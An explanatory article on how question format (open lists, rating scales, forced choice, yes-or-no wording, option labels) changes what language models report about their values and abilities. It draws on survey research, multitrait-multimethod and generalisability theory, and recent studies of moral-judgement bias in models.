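# How question format shapes what AI systems report about their own capabilities, values and categories

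## What a question format is and what surveys of people found

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Researchers often study assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, by asking them what they can do, which values they put first, how far they agree with a statement or which things belong together. An answer in which a model describes its own abilities, values, preferences or behaviour is a self-report. Any question that prompts a self-report has an elicitation format, which is the form of the question together with the answers it permits, such as an open list, a scale from 1 to 5 or a choice between two options. Published studies often present self-reports as facts about the model, although changing only the format can change the answers.

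*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave several thousand short dilemmas to GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and scored its answers on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. When the model rated possible responses one at a time, its top value was Stimulation (novelty and excitement). Its top value was Self-Direction (independence) when it chose between two responses, and Security when it wrote its own advice. In one dilemma, it gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but preferred a different response in all eight paired comparisons, and its own advice was about seeing a divorce lawyer and regaining control.

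The researchers inferred the model's values from its answers, without asking it to name them. Only about half of its paired choices were usable, so missing data may explain some of the disagreement. The rest looks like a format effect, which is a change in the reported answer that the format causes while the model and the subject stay the same. Real structure is a pattern in the model that persists when the format changes, or that predicts something researchers measure independently of the question. Survey researchers had to distinguish the two in people long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a computer.

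### The main formats

A single topic, what someone wants from a job, is enough to show the formats in common use.

| Format | Example | What the respondent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing | "List the things you look for in a job." | Recall the items, word them, and decide when to stop |
| Naming | "What would you call a job like this one?" | Find a single label without any options |
| Rating | "How important is pay, from 1 to 5?" | Judge one item alone and fit the judgement to someone else's scale |
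| Ranking | "Put these five features in order." | Compare all the items and break every tie |
| Forced choice | "Pay or security?" | Take one of the options, even if both fit or neither does |
| Exchange rate | "How much pay would you give up for an extra week of holiday?" | Express one good in units of another |
| Sorting | "Put these thirty features into groups." | Decide what counts as similar and how many groups to make |
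| Interview | Open questions, with follow-ups that depend on the answers | Keep up one account over many turns |

The question format is one part of an instrument, the complete procedure that turns answers into a score. The other parts are the prompt, the number of times the researcher asks, and the scoring. Free lists, names and interviews also need a scorer, which can be a person, a classifier or another model, to turn free text into categories or numbers. Any errors the scorer makes affect the result.

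Scoring rules can also limit what a format can show. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) defines three versions of forced choice for a block of *t* statements. If respondents pick only the statement that fits best, it scores *t* and the others score 1 each. If they rank the whole block, the scores run from *t* down to 1. If they mark the best and worst fit, these score 3 and 1, and the rest score 2. With four statements, the scores therefore always add up to 7, 10 or 8 respectively. Someone who cares intensely about all four things gets the same total as someone who cares about none of them, so the scores show which value outranks which but not how strong any of them is. Ratings have the opposite problem, since a respondent can give everything a 5 and leave no order.

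The psychologist Norbert Schwarz (1988), in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*, describes the steps people go through to answer a question about how often they do something. They work out which behaviour the question means, then either recall instances of it and decide whether those fall within the period in question, or infer a plausible figure from general knowledge. They then fit the result to the scale and perhaps edit it to make a better impression. The question's format can influence any of these steps.

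### How a language model produces an answer

A language model may not go through the same steps. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. An answer is therefore a single draw from a distribution. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.55 and option B 0.45, a researcher who asks once gets A or B and can't tell that the two were nearly tied. Asking a hundred times would show a roughly even split. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so this model would answer A every time and appear to have a firm opinion. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, avoided this by drawing 50 answers to each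 question at temperature 1 and comparing the distributions, much as a pollster compares samples of people.

Training also shapes the character that answers. Developers first train a base model to predict a very large body of text. This model will continue a questionnaire in almost any voice and often breaks the questionnaire's instructions. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of answers, which produces the assistant that uses the word "I". Models may need this second stage even to fill in a form. In the STONIC experiment, the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B returned no usable ratings, while the assistant version almost always returned them. When an assistant writes that it values honesty, readers cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it describes how the model behaves or repeats something that training rewarded.

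A conversation with an AI model also starts from whatever text the software supplies, so previous conversations have no influence unless the software copies them in. Within one conversation, earlier answers are part of the text and can make later answers more consistent with them. People remember answering one form of a question, so pollsters give the second form to a different group and hope the groups are alike. With a model, researchers can test both forms on the same respondent in separate conversations, as often as the budget allows.

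Pikuliak (2024), in *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models*, warns against assuming that a model can introspect or that it holds consistent opinions, as surveys mostly assume of people. Questionnaires designed for people also lack a check for random answers. Pikuliak added such a check to a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, who had concluded that the opinions of Anthropic's model Claude were most similar to those of Western and South American countries. A hypothetical model that gave every option equal probability had an average similarity of 0.664 to the countries' answers, compared with 0.659 for Claude, and it scored higher than Claude for 53.8% of the countries. Pikuliak doubts that Claude was guessing, because its scores did not depend on the number of options, as a guesser's would. Still, the similarity scores are weak evidence that Claude has a Western outlook,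 since random guessing can match them.

### Open and closed questions

Survey researchers study format mainly with split-ballot experiments, in which comparable groups of people answer different forms of one question. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that researchers rely on this method because opinions can't be checked against records. An employer's records could confirm someone's hourly pay, but no such record exists for whether old people should live with their grown children. Researchers can check whether two forms of an opinion question get the same results, but when the results differ, they usually can't tell from the experiment which form is better.

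In 1979 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a comparison of this kind. One group of respondents chose what they would most prefer in a job from a card with five entries: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, or important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other group answered in their own words. With the card, 59.1% chose accomplishment and 17.2% chose advancement. Without it, 21.3% gave answers classed as "stimulating work", the nearest equivalent of accomplishment, and only 1.8% mentioned promotion. Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five entries, because people talked about pleasant work, working conditions or liking the job. Only about 1% of those who had the card gave an answer that wasn't on it. The results for income and job security were almost the same in both forms.

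Schuman and Presser repeated the comparison twice with a new list built from the open group's answers, in case the original list was at fault. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed forms still gave different shares for the categories they had in common. The gap was wider for another of their questions, about what best prepares children for life. When given a list, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves", but only 4.6% gave an answer that fitted that heading when asked the open question.

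Analysts who know about such gaps often compare groups instead of relying on the percentages, assuming that question form affects each group equally. Schuman and Presser called this assumption "form-resistant correlation". It often holds, but it failed in the first work experiment, where men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when shown the card, but not in the open answers.

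In a study published in *Science* in 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked people to name the most important problem facing the United States. One version of the question was open, and the other listed four problems that people rarely bring up: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. In the open version, 2.4% mentioned any of the four, but 60% chose one when given the list, even though they were free to name a different problem. A percentage from a closed question is therefore a share among the listed options, and it can be a poor guide to how the same item would compare with everything else people care about.

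Open questions are not necessarily more accurate than closed ones. A common worry is that they measure how well people can put things into words. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answers open questions, and that the few who do not seem uninterested in the topic rather than unable to reply. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found experimentally that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. But Schuman and Presser had indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately. Salganik points out in *Wiki surveys* that closed questions came to dominate the field because coding free text is slow and expensive.

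A closed list of answers is convenient, but it can leave out the ones people would prefer. Salganik helped run a survey for the New York City Mayor's Office in which respondents chose between pairs of ideas for a greener city. The survey began with 25 ideas from the office, and respondents added 464 of their own. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents, so a closed list of the original 25 would have missed them.

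### Response scales

People take clues from the range of answers a survey offers. In a 1985 experiment, Schwarz and three colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Half of them saw answers that ran in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". For the other half, the answers ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the low scale, 16.2% reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the high scale.

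Schwarz considers two explanations. People may take the middle of the scale as the usual amount and estimate their own viewing from there, or they may know roughly how much they watch and avoid an answer that looks extreme. The scale should most affect answers about people they know little about if they are estimating, but answers about themselves if they are avoiding embarrassment. American students reported on their own weekly viewing, a close friend's, or that of a typical student at their university. The share who gave more than ten hours differed between the high and low scales by 32 percentage points for themselves, 37 for the friend and 58 for the typical student, which fits the first explanation. *Frequency Reports Across Age Groups* lists similar effects for purchases, sexual partners and physical symptoms, again weaker where people remember the behaviour well.

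The scale matters less when a respondent has something definite to report. A large shift between formats therefore suggests that the respondent put the answer together on the spot from whatever was available, including the scale.

The range can also change what the question means. Two groups were asked, in the same words, how often they were "really irritated". Those whose scale began at "several times daily" went on to describe milder annoyances than those whose scale began at "several times a year". The numerals matter too. *Rating Scales* describes an experiment in which people rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale. When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves between 0 and 5. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent range, −5 to 0. People probably read 0 as a lack of success and −5 as outright failure.

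These effects also occur with factual questions. In 1976, Locander and Burton asked people by telephone about their family income, using a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it was more than a certain sum. They found that 37.5% of families had $15,000 or more when the questions started at $5,000 and went up, but 63.7% did when the questions started at $25,000 and went down. Income has a true value, so at least one of these figures was badly wrong.

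A response style is a distortion that a respondent brings to question after question, whatever the content. The best-known one is a tendency to agree. Schuman and Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others about the reverse claim. If content alone decided the answers, the share agreeing with the first claim should have equaled the share disagreeing with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. The order of the options mattered far less in experiments by Kalton and colleagues, who read the options aloud and found that an option gained about two percentage points when it came first.

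These results cannot be applied directly to models. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and earlier, of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, for five such effects found in people, and no model reproduced all five. All nine also changed their answers in response to misspellings and scrambled letters, which people handle easily. The human experiments are more useful for designing tests of models than for predicting the results.

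### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. Depending on the survey, 20 to 40 percent of people offered an opinion on this and similarly fictitious or unknown laws, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). In one experiment, the share giving an opinion fell from 24 to 4 percent when interviewers added the option of not having thought much about the issue. Schuman and Presser got much the same result with two real but obscure bills, on which 30 percent gave an opinion, but 10 percent or fewer did when "no opinion" was offered.

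So a fluent answer is poor evidence that the respondent had anything to report. The experiment also provides a control that works on any respondent, including a model, because the researcher knows in advance that no respondent can have a genuine opinion about the act.

Pseudo-opinions can still follow a pattern, however. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the question in 2013, online and with "unsure" as an option, and 15% still took a side. Other respondents read that President Obama wanted the Public Affairs Act repealed, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When the proposal was attributed to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. The answers followed a strong and sensible pattern of party loyalty, which someone could mistake for a real division of opinion about the act.

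Offering an escape option also has a drawback. Kalton and Schuman report that, on real issues, first asking people whether they have an opinion typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Some of those people presumably had a weak opinion that the ordinary form would have recorded.

### Two opposite errors

An analyst who saw only the job card would report that most people want accomplishment from their work above all else. That mistakes a format effect for a trait, which is one of two errors also at issue with language models. The other is to dismiss a real trait because it did not appear in one format. For example, it was easy to infer wrongly that few Americans cared about global warming, because for years few mentioned it when pollsters asked for the most important problem facing the country. Yeager et al. objected in 2011 that the question covers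 only the United States and the present day. People who worried about the whole world or the future had no reason to mention global warming.

Avoiding one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. If researchers believe every answer, they will credit models with values that came from the list of options. But rejecting every answer that changes with the question format would also mean rejecting the opinions of people who want to stop global warming. *Measurement*, a paper on ageing and self-report, describes the same difficulty with differences between age groups, which may be real, may come from the way the groups answer, or may be a mixture of the two in unknown proportions.

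Asking again in a second format can sometimes help show whether the first format produced the answer. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways of managing emotion at work in each. The more conscientious characters chose genuine expression less often, a result odd enough that the forced choice itself might have produced it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, this time having the model rate each strategy from 1 to 5. The pattern returned, with a rank correlation of −0.516 between conscientiousness and genuine expression, so the forced choice had not created it. However, the second run used the same characters and scenarios, and it confirms only how GPT-5.4 plays a conscientious person. Neither run tested whether GPT-5.4 has such a trait when it answers as itself.

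## How measurement theory separates format from structure

Answers to the same question in two formats almost never agree perfectly, so a researcher comparing them has to decide how much agreement is enough. Psychologists faced this problem in personality testing, and their solutions work for any respondent whose answers can be scored.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. For example, a classmate's rating of a child's courtesy reflects the child's manners, but also how much the classmate likes the child in general, which would affect a rating of honesty just as much. Researchers can't separate these influences if they measure only one trait with one method. Campbell and Fiske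 proposed measuring at least two traits in the same respondents, each by at least two methods, and correlating every measure with every other. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.

These figures come from an example that they invented:

| Measures | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trait A by method 1, trait A by method 2 | Trait only | 0.57 |
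| Traits A and B, both by method 1 | Method only | 0.51 |
| Traits A and B, both by method 2 | Method only | 0.68 |
| Trait A by method 1, trait B by method 2 | Neither | 0.22 |

The 0.57 has to be clearly above zero, which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. It also has to exceed the 0.22, since two measures of one trait should agree better than two measures that share neither trait nor method. Ideally it should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by one method. It is higher than 0.51 but not 0.68, so under method 2 the method matters more than the trait. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. The last three requirements concern discriminant validity, or whether a measure distinguishes its trait from others. Both 0.51 and 0.22 relate trait A to trait B, so the difference between them shows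 the influence of method 1.

Real tests did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Noise explains only part of that low correlation. The word-association scores had a reliability of 0.28 and the ratings 0.82, so even perfect agreement about courtesy would have produced a correlation of only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.28 × 0.82). Agreement was better among trainee clinical psychologists who rated themselves and their teammates. Their self-ratings of assertiveness correlated 0.46 with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness, but slightly more, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness.

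Separating format from structure requires methods that differ greatly from one another. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models that uses a direct prompt, a paraphrase and a translation as its methods. Agreement between a prompt and its paraphrase would sit near the reliability end.

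Self-ratings can be stable across runs yet disagree with results from another question format. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote statements about typical assistant behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, for models to rate from 1 to 5, and scenarios about the same behaviours with four possible responses. The ratings were very stable between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. However, the ranking of the 25 models by self-rating was almost unrelated to their ranking on the scenarios (mean correlation −0.067).

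### Splitting a score into parts

A matrix with fifteen items and five formats is unwieldy. Generalisability theory, set out by the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues in 1972, reduces the matrix to a few variances. Hung (2026) applied the theory to AI preferences in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. A small invented example shows how the theory works.

Suppose models A and B answer questions about honesty, kindness and caution, both as ratings and as forced choices, with five repeats of each question in each format. The researcher puts both formats on a common scale and subtracts each row's mean. The table shows the averages over the repeats.

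| | Honesty | Kindness | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, rating | +1 | +4 | −5 |
| Model A, forced choice | +5 | −2 | −3 |
| Model B, rating | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| Model B, forced choice | +7 | −4 | −3 |

A researcher who used only ratings would report that model A puts kindness first, and one who used only forced choice would report honesty. Generalisability theory treats each single answer as a sum:

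score = item + model × item + format × item + model × format × item + residual

The item part is the average of each column: +4, −1 and −3. Model A averages +3, +1 and −4 over the two formats. Subtracting the column averages gives its model-by-item part: −1, +2 and −1. Model B's has the same values with opposite signs. Ratings average +2, +1 and −3 over the two models, so the format-by-item part for ratings is −2, +2 and 0. For A's rating of kindness, these three parts add up to −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. The table has 4, so the three-way part is +1. The residual is the variation between repeats, and this example uses an invented variance of 5 for it.

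Squaring and averaging these effects would overstate them, because noise adds to every square. Analysis of variance corrects for this. For each part, the researcher adds up the squared effects over all twelve cells, multiplies by the five repeats and divides by the degrees of freedom, which are 2 for every part here. The mean squares are 260 for item, 60 for model × item, 80 for format × item and 20 for the three-way part. The three-way mean square includes the residual, so the three-way variance is (20 − 5)/5 = 3. The model × item mean square includes both the residual and the three-way part, so the model × item variance is (60 − 20)/(5 × 2) = 4. The same kind of subtraction gives the other two variances.

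| Part | What it means here | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Honesty scores above caution for both models in both formats | 7 |
| Model × item | A leans towards kindness more than B does | 4 |
| Format × item | Ratings favour kindness over honesty for both models | 6 |
| Model × format × item | A leads B on kindness by 6 points in ratings but 2 in forced choice | 3 |
| Residual | A model's answers vary between repeats | 5 |

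The share of a model's distinctive profile that changes with the format is then

format dependence = V(model × format × item) / [V(model × format × item) + V(model × item)]

which is 3/(3 + 4) = 0.43. A value near 0 means that the differences between models persist across formats, and a value near 1 means that each format produces its own. Hung's estimate for AI preferences was 0.88.

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that a fresh set of formats and repeats would reproduce. For *F* formats and *R* repeats, it is

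V(model × item) / [V(model × item) + V(model × format × item)/*F* + V(residual)/(*F* × *R*)]

With two formats and five repeats, the coefficient is 4/(4 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 0.67. Asking once in one format would give 0.33. Going from five repeats to ten raises 0.67 only to 0.70, while going from two formats to four raises it to 0.80. More repeats reduce only the residual, so with two formats the coefficient can't pass 0.73 however often the researcher asks.

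Consistency across repeats can therefore make scores look much more reliable than they are. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated language models marking written requests by 120 learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.91 to 0.94 on a standard reliability index. Once Kishore counted differences between prompts and between models as error, the coefficient for a single run was 0.74.

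Neither formula includes the format × item component, because it moves both models' ratings in the same direction and doesn't affect the comparison between them. The formulas therefore work for the claim that A cares more about kindness than B does. A ranking of a single model's values has to count format × item as error too, because the general tilt of ratings towards kindness helped to produce the result that A puts kindness first.

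Small designs also give very uncertain estimates. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models' average marks was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An estimate can also be negative, and researchers usually set it to zero when that happens. Hung notes that such a zero means the design could not separate the effect from noise, and the effect may still exist. Noise can also push format dependence well above zero, so Hung computed it on simulated data with no format effect as well.

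### Are preferences there before the question?

Calling the model-by-item part signal and the three-way part error assumes that the formats measure something behind the answers. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) makes this assumption a requirement by defining a test as valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations like those in Campbell and Fiske's matrix can be evidence of validity, but they do not constitute it. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three researchers, adds that a cause of differences between people need not be a process inside any one person. So even if a factor called caution explained how 25 models differ, it would not follow that any of them contains a caution mechanism.

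The rival view is that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic takes this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), mainly because of experiments on preference reversal. He illustrates it with a borrowed joke about a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them.

In one of these, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran in a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The first offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People chose each about equally often, but when they named a minimum selling price, about 88% asked more for the second bet. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. This violates procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of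 asking should produce the same order. Weighing satisfies this principle, since a pan balance and a sliding scale give the same result about which of two objects is heavier.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the reversals disappear. They tested thirteen objections, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. These results fit the view that people have existing preferences, since the penalties may have removed mistakes. They also fit Slovic's view, since the penalties may have taught people to build consistent preferences.

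Constructed answers can be systematic. Slovic's explanation for preference reversals is that asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money. As this explanation predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were nonmonetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

Which view is right may depend on the question. In *Value Elicitation*, Fischhoff (1991) argues that disciplines differ in what they assume people have ready to report, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into the answers. He opens with two real survey questions, one asking how happy people are these days and the other asking what they would have paid to avoid getting tired easily on one recent occasion. Most people have some idea of how happy they are, but few can have had a price ready. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012)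 take a middle position, in which people build specific preferences from more basic values.

A language model computes every answer when asked, so in a literal sense it constructs all of them. It is still an open question whether its computations for different question formats draw on anything in common. Researchers can investigate this without first deciding whether to call the common element a preference.

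### Why agreement is not proof

Different question formats can produce similar results because they share a source of error. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. One analyst attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor common to all four combinations of subject and format. That factor could have been workshop experience or skill with the multiple-choice answer sheets that every part of the test used. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required more varied methods.

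Kishore deliberately built such a fault into his simulation by making the artificial markers reward length. The coefficient rose to 0.93 with four prompts and three models, and the combined marks correlated 0.88 with those of the simulated human raters. Both figures were high despite the bias, which inflated the variance that the method counts as signal. He detected the bias only by checking directly whether longer texts got higher marks from the models than from the humans.

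With self-reports, the fault that formats share may be a learned self-description. If training has taught a model to present itself as honest and helpful, it can do so in a rating, a ranking or an interview, and its answers will correlate highly across formats whether or not the description is accurate. The same description may also influence models that act as judges. One of Contreras's scales measured how far a model adapts to users and engages with them. Models' self-reports on this scale correlated 0.53 with other models' ratings of their responses, but only 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras treats this as suggestive because the sample was only 25 models, but a study that checked self-reports only against AI judges would have missed the weak agreement with humans. Asking a model the same question about AI assistants in general can help show whether its self-report is just a description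 it would give of any assistant.

### Why disagreement is not disproof

A low coefficient can mean that the models are alike. Honesty scores above average in all four rows of the invented example, and this stable preference contributes to the item part, which the coefficient excludes. If A and B had identical profiles in every format, V(model × item) would be zero and so would the coefficient, even though the profiles had not changed with the format. Hung therefore warns against reading a zero as evidence that models are indifferent to an outcome.

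Two formats may also measure different things. Someone can rate both honesty and kindness 5 out of 5 and still choose honesty over a kind lie. Both answers are accurate, because the rating concerns each value alone and the choice concerns a conflict between them. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat ratings as evidence of what a model endorses in isolation, and choices as evidence of what it does under conflict. Across 17 model configurations, the ranking of the ten values based on ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the ranking based on choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking based on free answers. The lower figure may be partly due to the software that scored the free answers.

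Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman had argued that, strictly, each measuring procedure defines its own concept and should have its own name. Under that rule, "rated honesty" and "chosen honesty" could never contradict each other, and no result could count against a claim about honesty in general. Campbell and Fiske instead ask for some convergence between methods. Researchers can hold themselves to that by stating, before they collect answers, which formats they regard as versions of the same question. Kishore similarly treats a reworded prompt as a different instrument if the rewording adds a new marking criterion.

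## Changing the wording, order and labels of a question

Language models often change their answer when a researcher swaps two options, relabels them, rewords the question or moves it elsewhere in a questionnaire, even when its meaning stays the same. A respondent with a settled view should give the same answer each time.

A model works from all the text before its answer, so the labels, the layout and any earlier questions can affect what it answers. If the options are labelled A and B, the probability of the token "A" depends on the content of option A, but it may also depend on how often "A" came next in similar training text. The label can change the answer when the options are nearly tied, but usually doesn't when the model has strong grounds for one of them.

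Researchers first studied these effects with exam questions, where a change in the model's answers shows up in its score. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024), Zheng and colleagues found that models favoured certain option letters, so moving the correct answer to another letter changed their scores. They called this selection bias. Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning, even when the changes were as trivial as extra spaces. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare several versions of each one. Presenting every question in all orders or labellings, called counterbalancing, lets them measure or cancel the effects of order and labels.

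### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

A model may answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes that action. It may favour the word "no", favour the option printed last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a set of questions to separate these explanations.

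The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning a model could write before answering. They answered 1.35 million questions, each in a new conversation. In every dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other eighteen.

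Huang first measured each model's stance by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. The rating question had 24 versions, which varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The stance, θ, is the average rating of the harmful course minus that of the rule-keeping course, on a scale from −1 to 1. It differed little between versions, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21.

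Huang's yes-or-no questions used either "approve" or "oppose", and printed either "yes" or "no" first. For each order, he took the probability that the model endorsed the harmful course when this required a "yes", and subtracted the probability when it required a "no". A consistent respondent would score 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.908 when "yes" came first, because it answered "no" to almost everything. His results imply a score of −0.484 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.696, measures the model's bias toward the word "no" in either order. Half the gap between them, −0.212, measures its bias toward the option printed last.

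This still leaves the word "yes" tied to the verdict it expresses. Huang therefore told the models to answer with letters, and crossed three features: "approve" or "oppose", whether A meant yes or no, and which answer came first. That makes eight versions. Score each affirmative answer +1 and each negative answer −1. A model that simply follows its stance will affirm one of "approve" and "oppose" and deny the other, so its scores average 0. Any other average is what Huang calls verdict attachment, a tendency to affirm or deny whatever the question proposes. The same eight answers also give the other effects:

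- Reversing the sign of the "oppose" answers before averaging gives the stance.
- Reversing the sign wherever A means no gives the pull of the letter A.
- Reversing the sign wherever the negative answer comes first gives the pull of the first position.

These are some of the results. The first three columns of figures come from the yes-or-no questions and the last from the letters.

| Configuration | Total yes-no bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
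|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had the largest apparent biases, and both had almost no verdict attachment once letters replaced the words. This also counts against the more charitable explanation that the models neither approved nor opposed, and so could reasonably answer "no" to both questions. If that were so, they would have kept denying both when the answers were letters. However, the letters introduced their own bias, which for Sonnet 4.5 was about 0.40 towards B. Sonnet 4.5's figures are also less certain than most, because many of its answers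 were unusable and the letter results cover only eleven dilemmas.

When GPT-5.6 Luna answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, whereas a consistent respondent would give it 50% of the time. The tendency remained when numbers, plus and minus signs or Chinese words replaced the letters. The model would still have passed an ordinary check that reversed the question and the order. In the yes-or-no questions, a pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency.

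A further test by Huang weakens this finding. He rewrote the whole question to propose the other course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the yes-or-no questions. The attachment may therefore be specific to questions about approving and opposing, rather than a general feature of Luna's judgements.

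Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. It cut Sonnet 4.5's total bias from −0.91 to −0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word effect at about −0.16. Huang found at least one effect distinguishable from zero in all 23 configurations, and in 20 of them after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The models nevertheless had fairly stable stances. When Huang asked models to give a decision in their own words and had other models classify the answers, 97.5% of the answers chose one course of action. These decisions agreed well with the ratings (the median correlation across dilemmas was 0.87). For these dilemmas, a single yes-or-no answer could misrepresent a stance that several other methods recovered.

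### Why easy questions hide a bias

A model may show little bias simply because the questions have obvious answers for it. Huang allows for this with a formula for the probability of endorsing the harmful course:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, and *m* is how far the wording shifts the model along the same scale. The sign is plus when the bias favours the harmful course and minus when it opposes it. The last term, *s*, describes how gradually the model's answers change from one side to the other as θ passes zero, with a small *s* meaning an abrupt switch.

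A hypothetical model with θ = 0.1, *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2 leans slightly towards the harmful course and has a bias towards answering "yes". When "yes" means endorsing that course, the model endorses it with probability σ((0.1 + 0.2)/0.2) = σ(1.5) = 0.82. When "no" means endorsing it, the probability is σ((0.1 − 0.2)/0.2) = σ(−0.5) = 0.38. A researcher who asked only whether the model approves of the harmful course would report that it usually does, and one who asked only whether the model opposes the course would report that it usually opposes it.

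The visible bias depends heavily on the other two terms, even though *m* is 0.2 in every row:

| θ | *s* | Endorses when this takes a "yes" | Endorses when this takes a "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The formula helps interpret low scores. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no word or position bias, although it was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, where a bias should show most. Its estimated *m* for the word effect was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09), so a modest bias remains possible. It also had a verdict attachment of +0.22, which the yes-or-no questions did not reveal. Gemini 3 Flash had a similarly low total, but it was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, so its low score is much weaker evidence of how easily wording could sway it.

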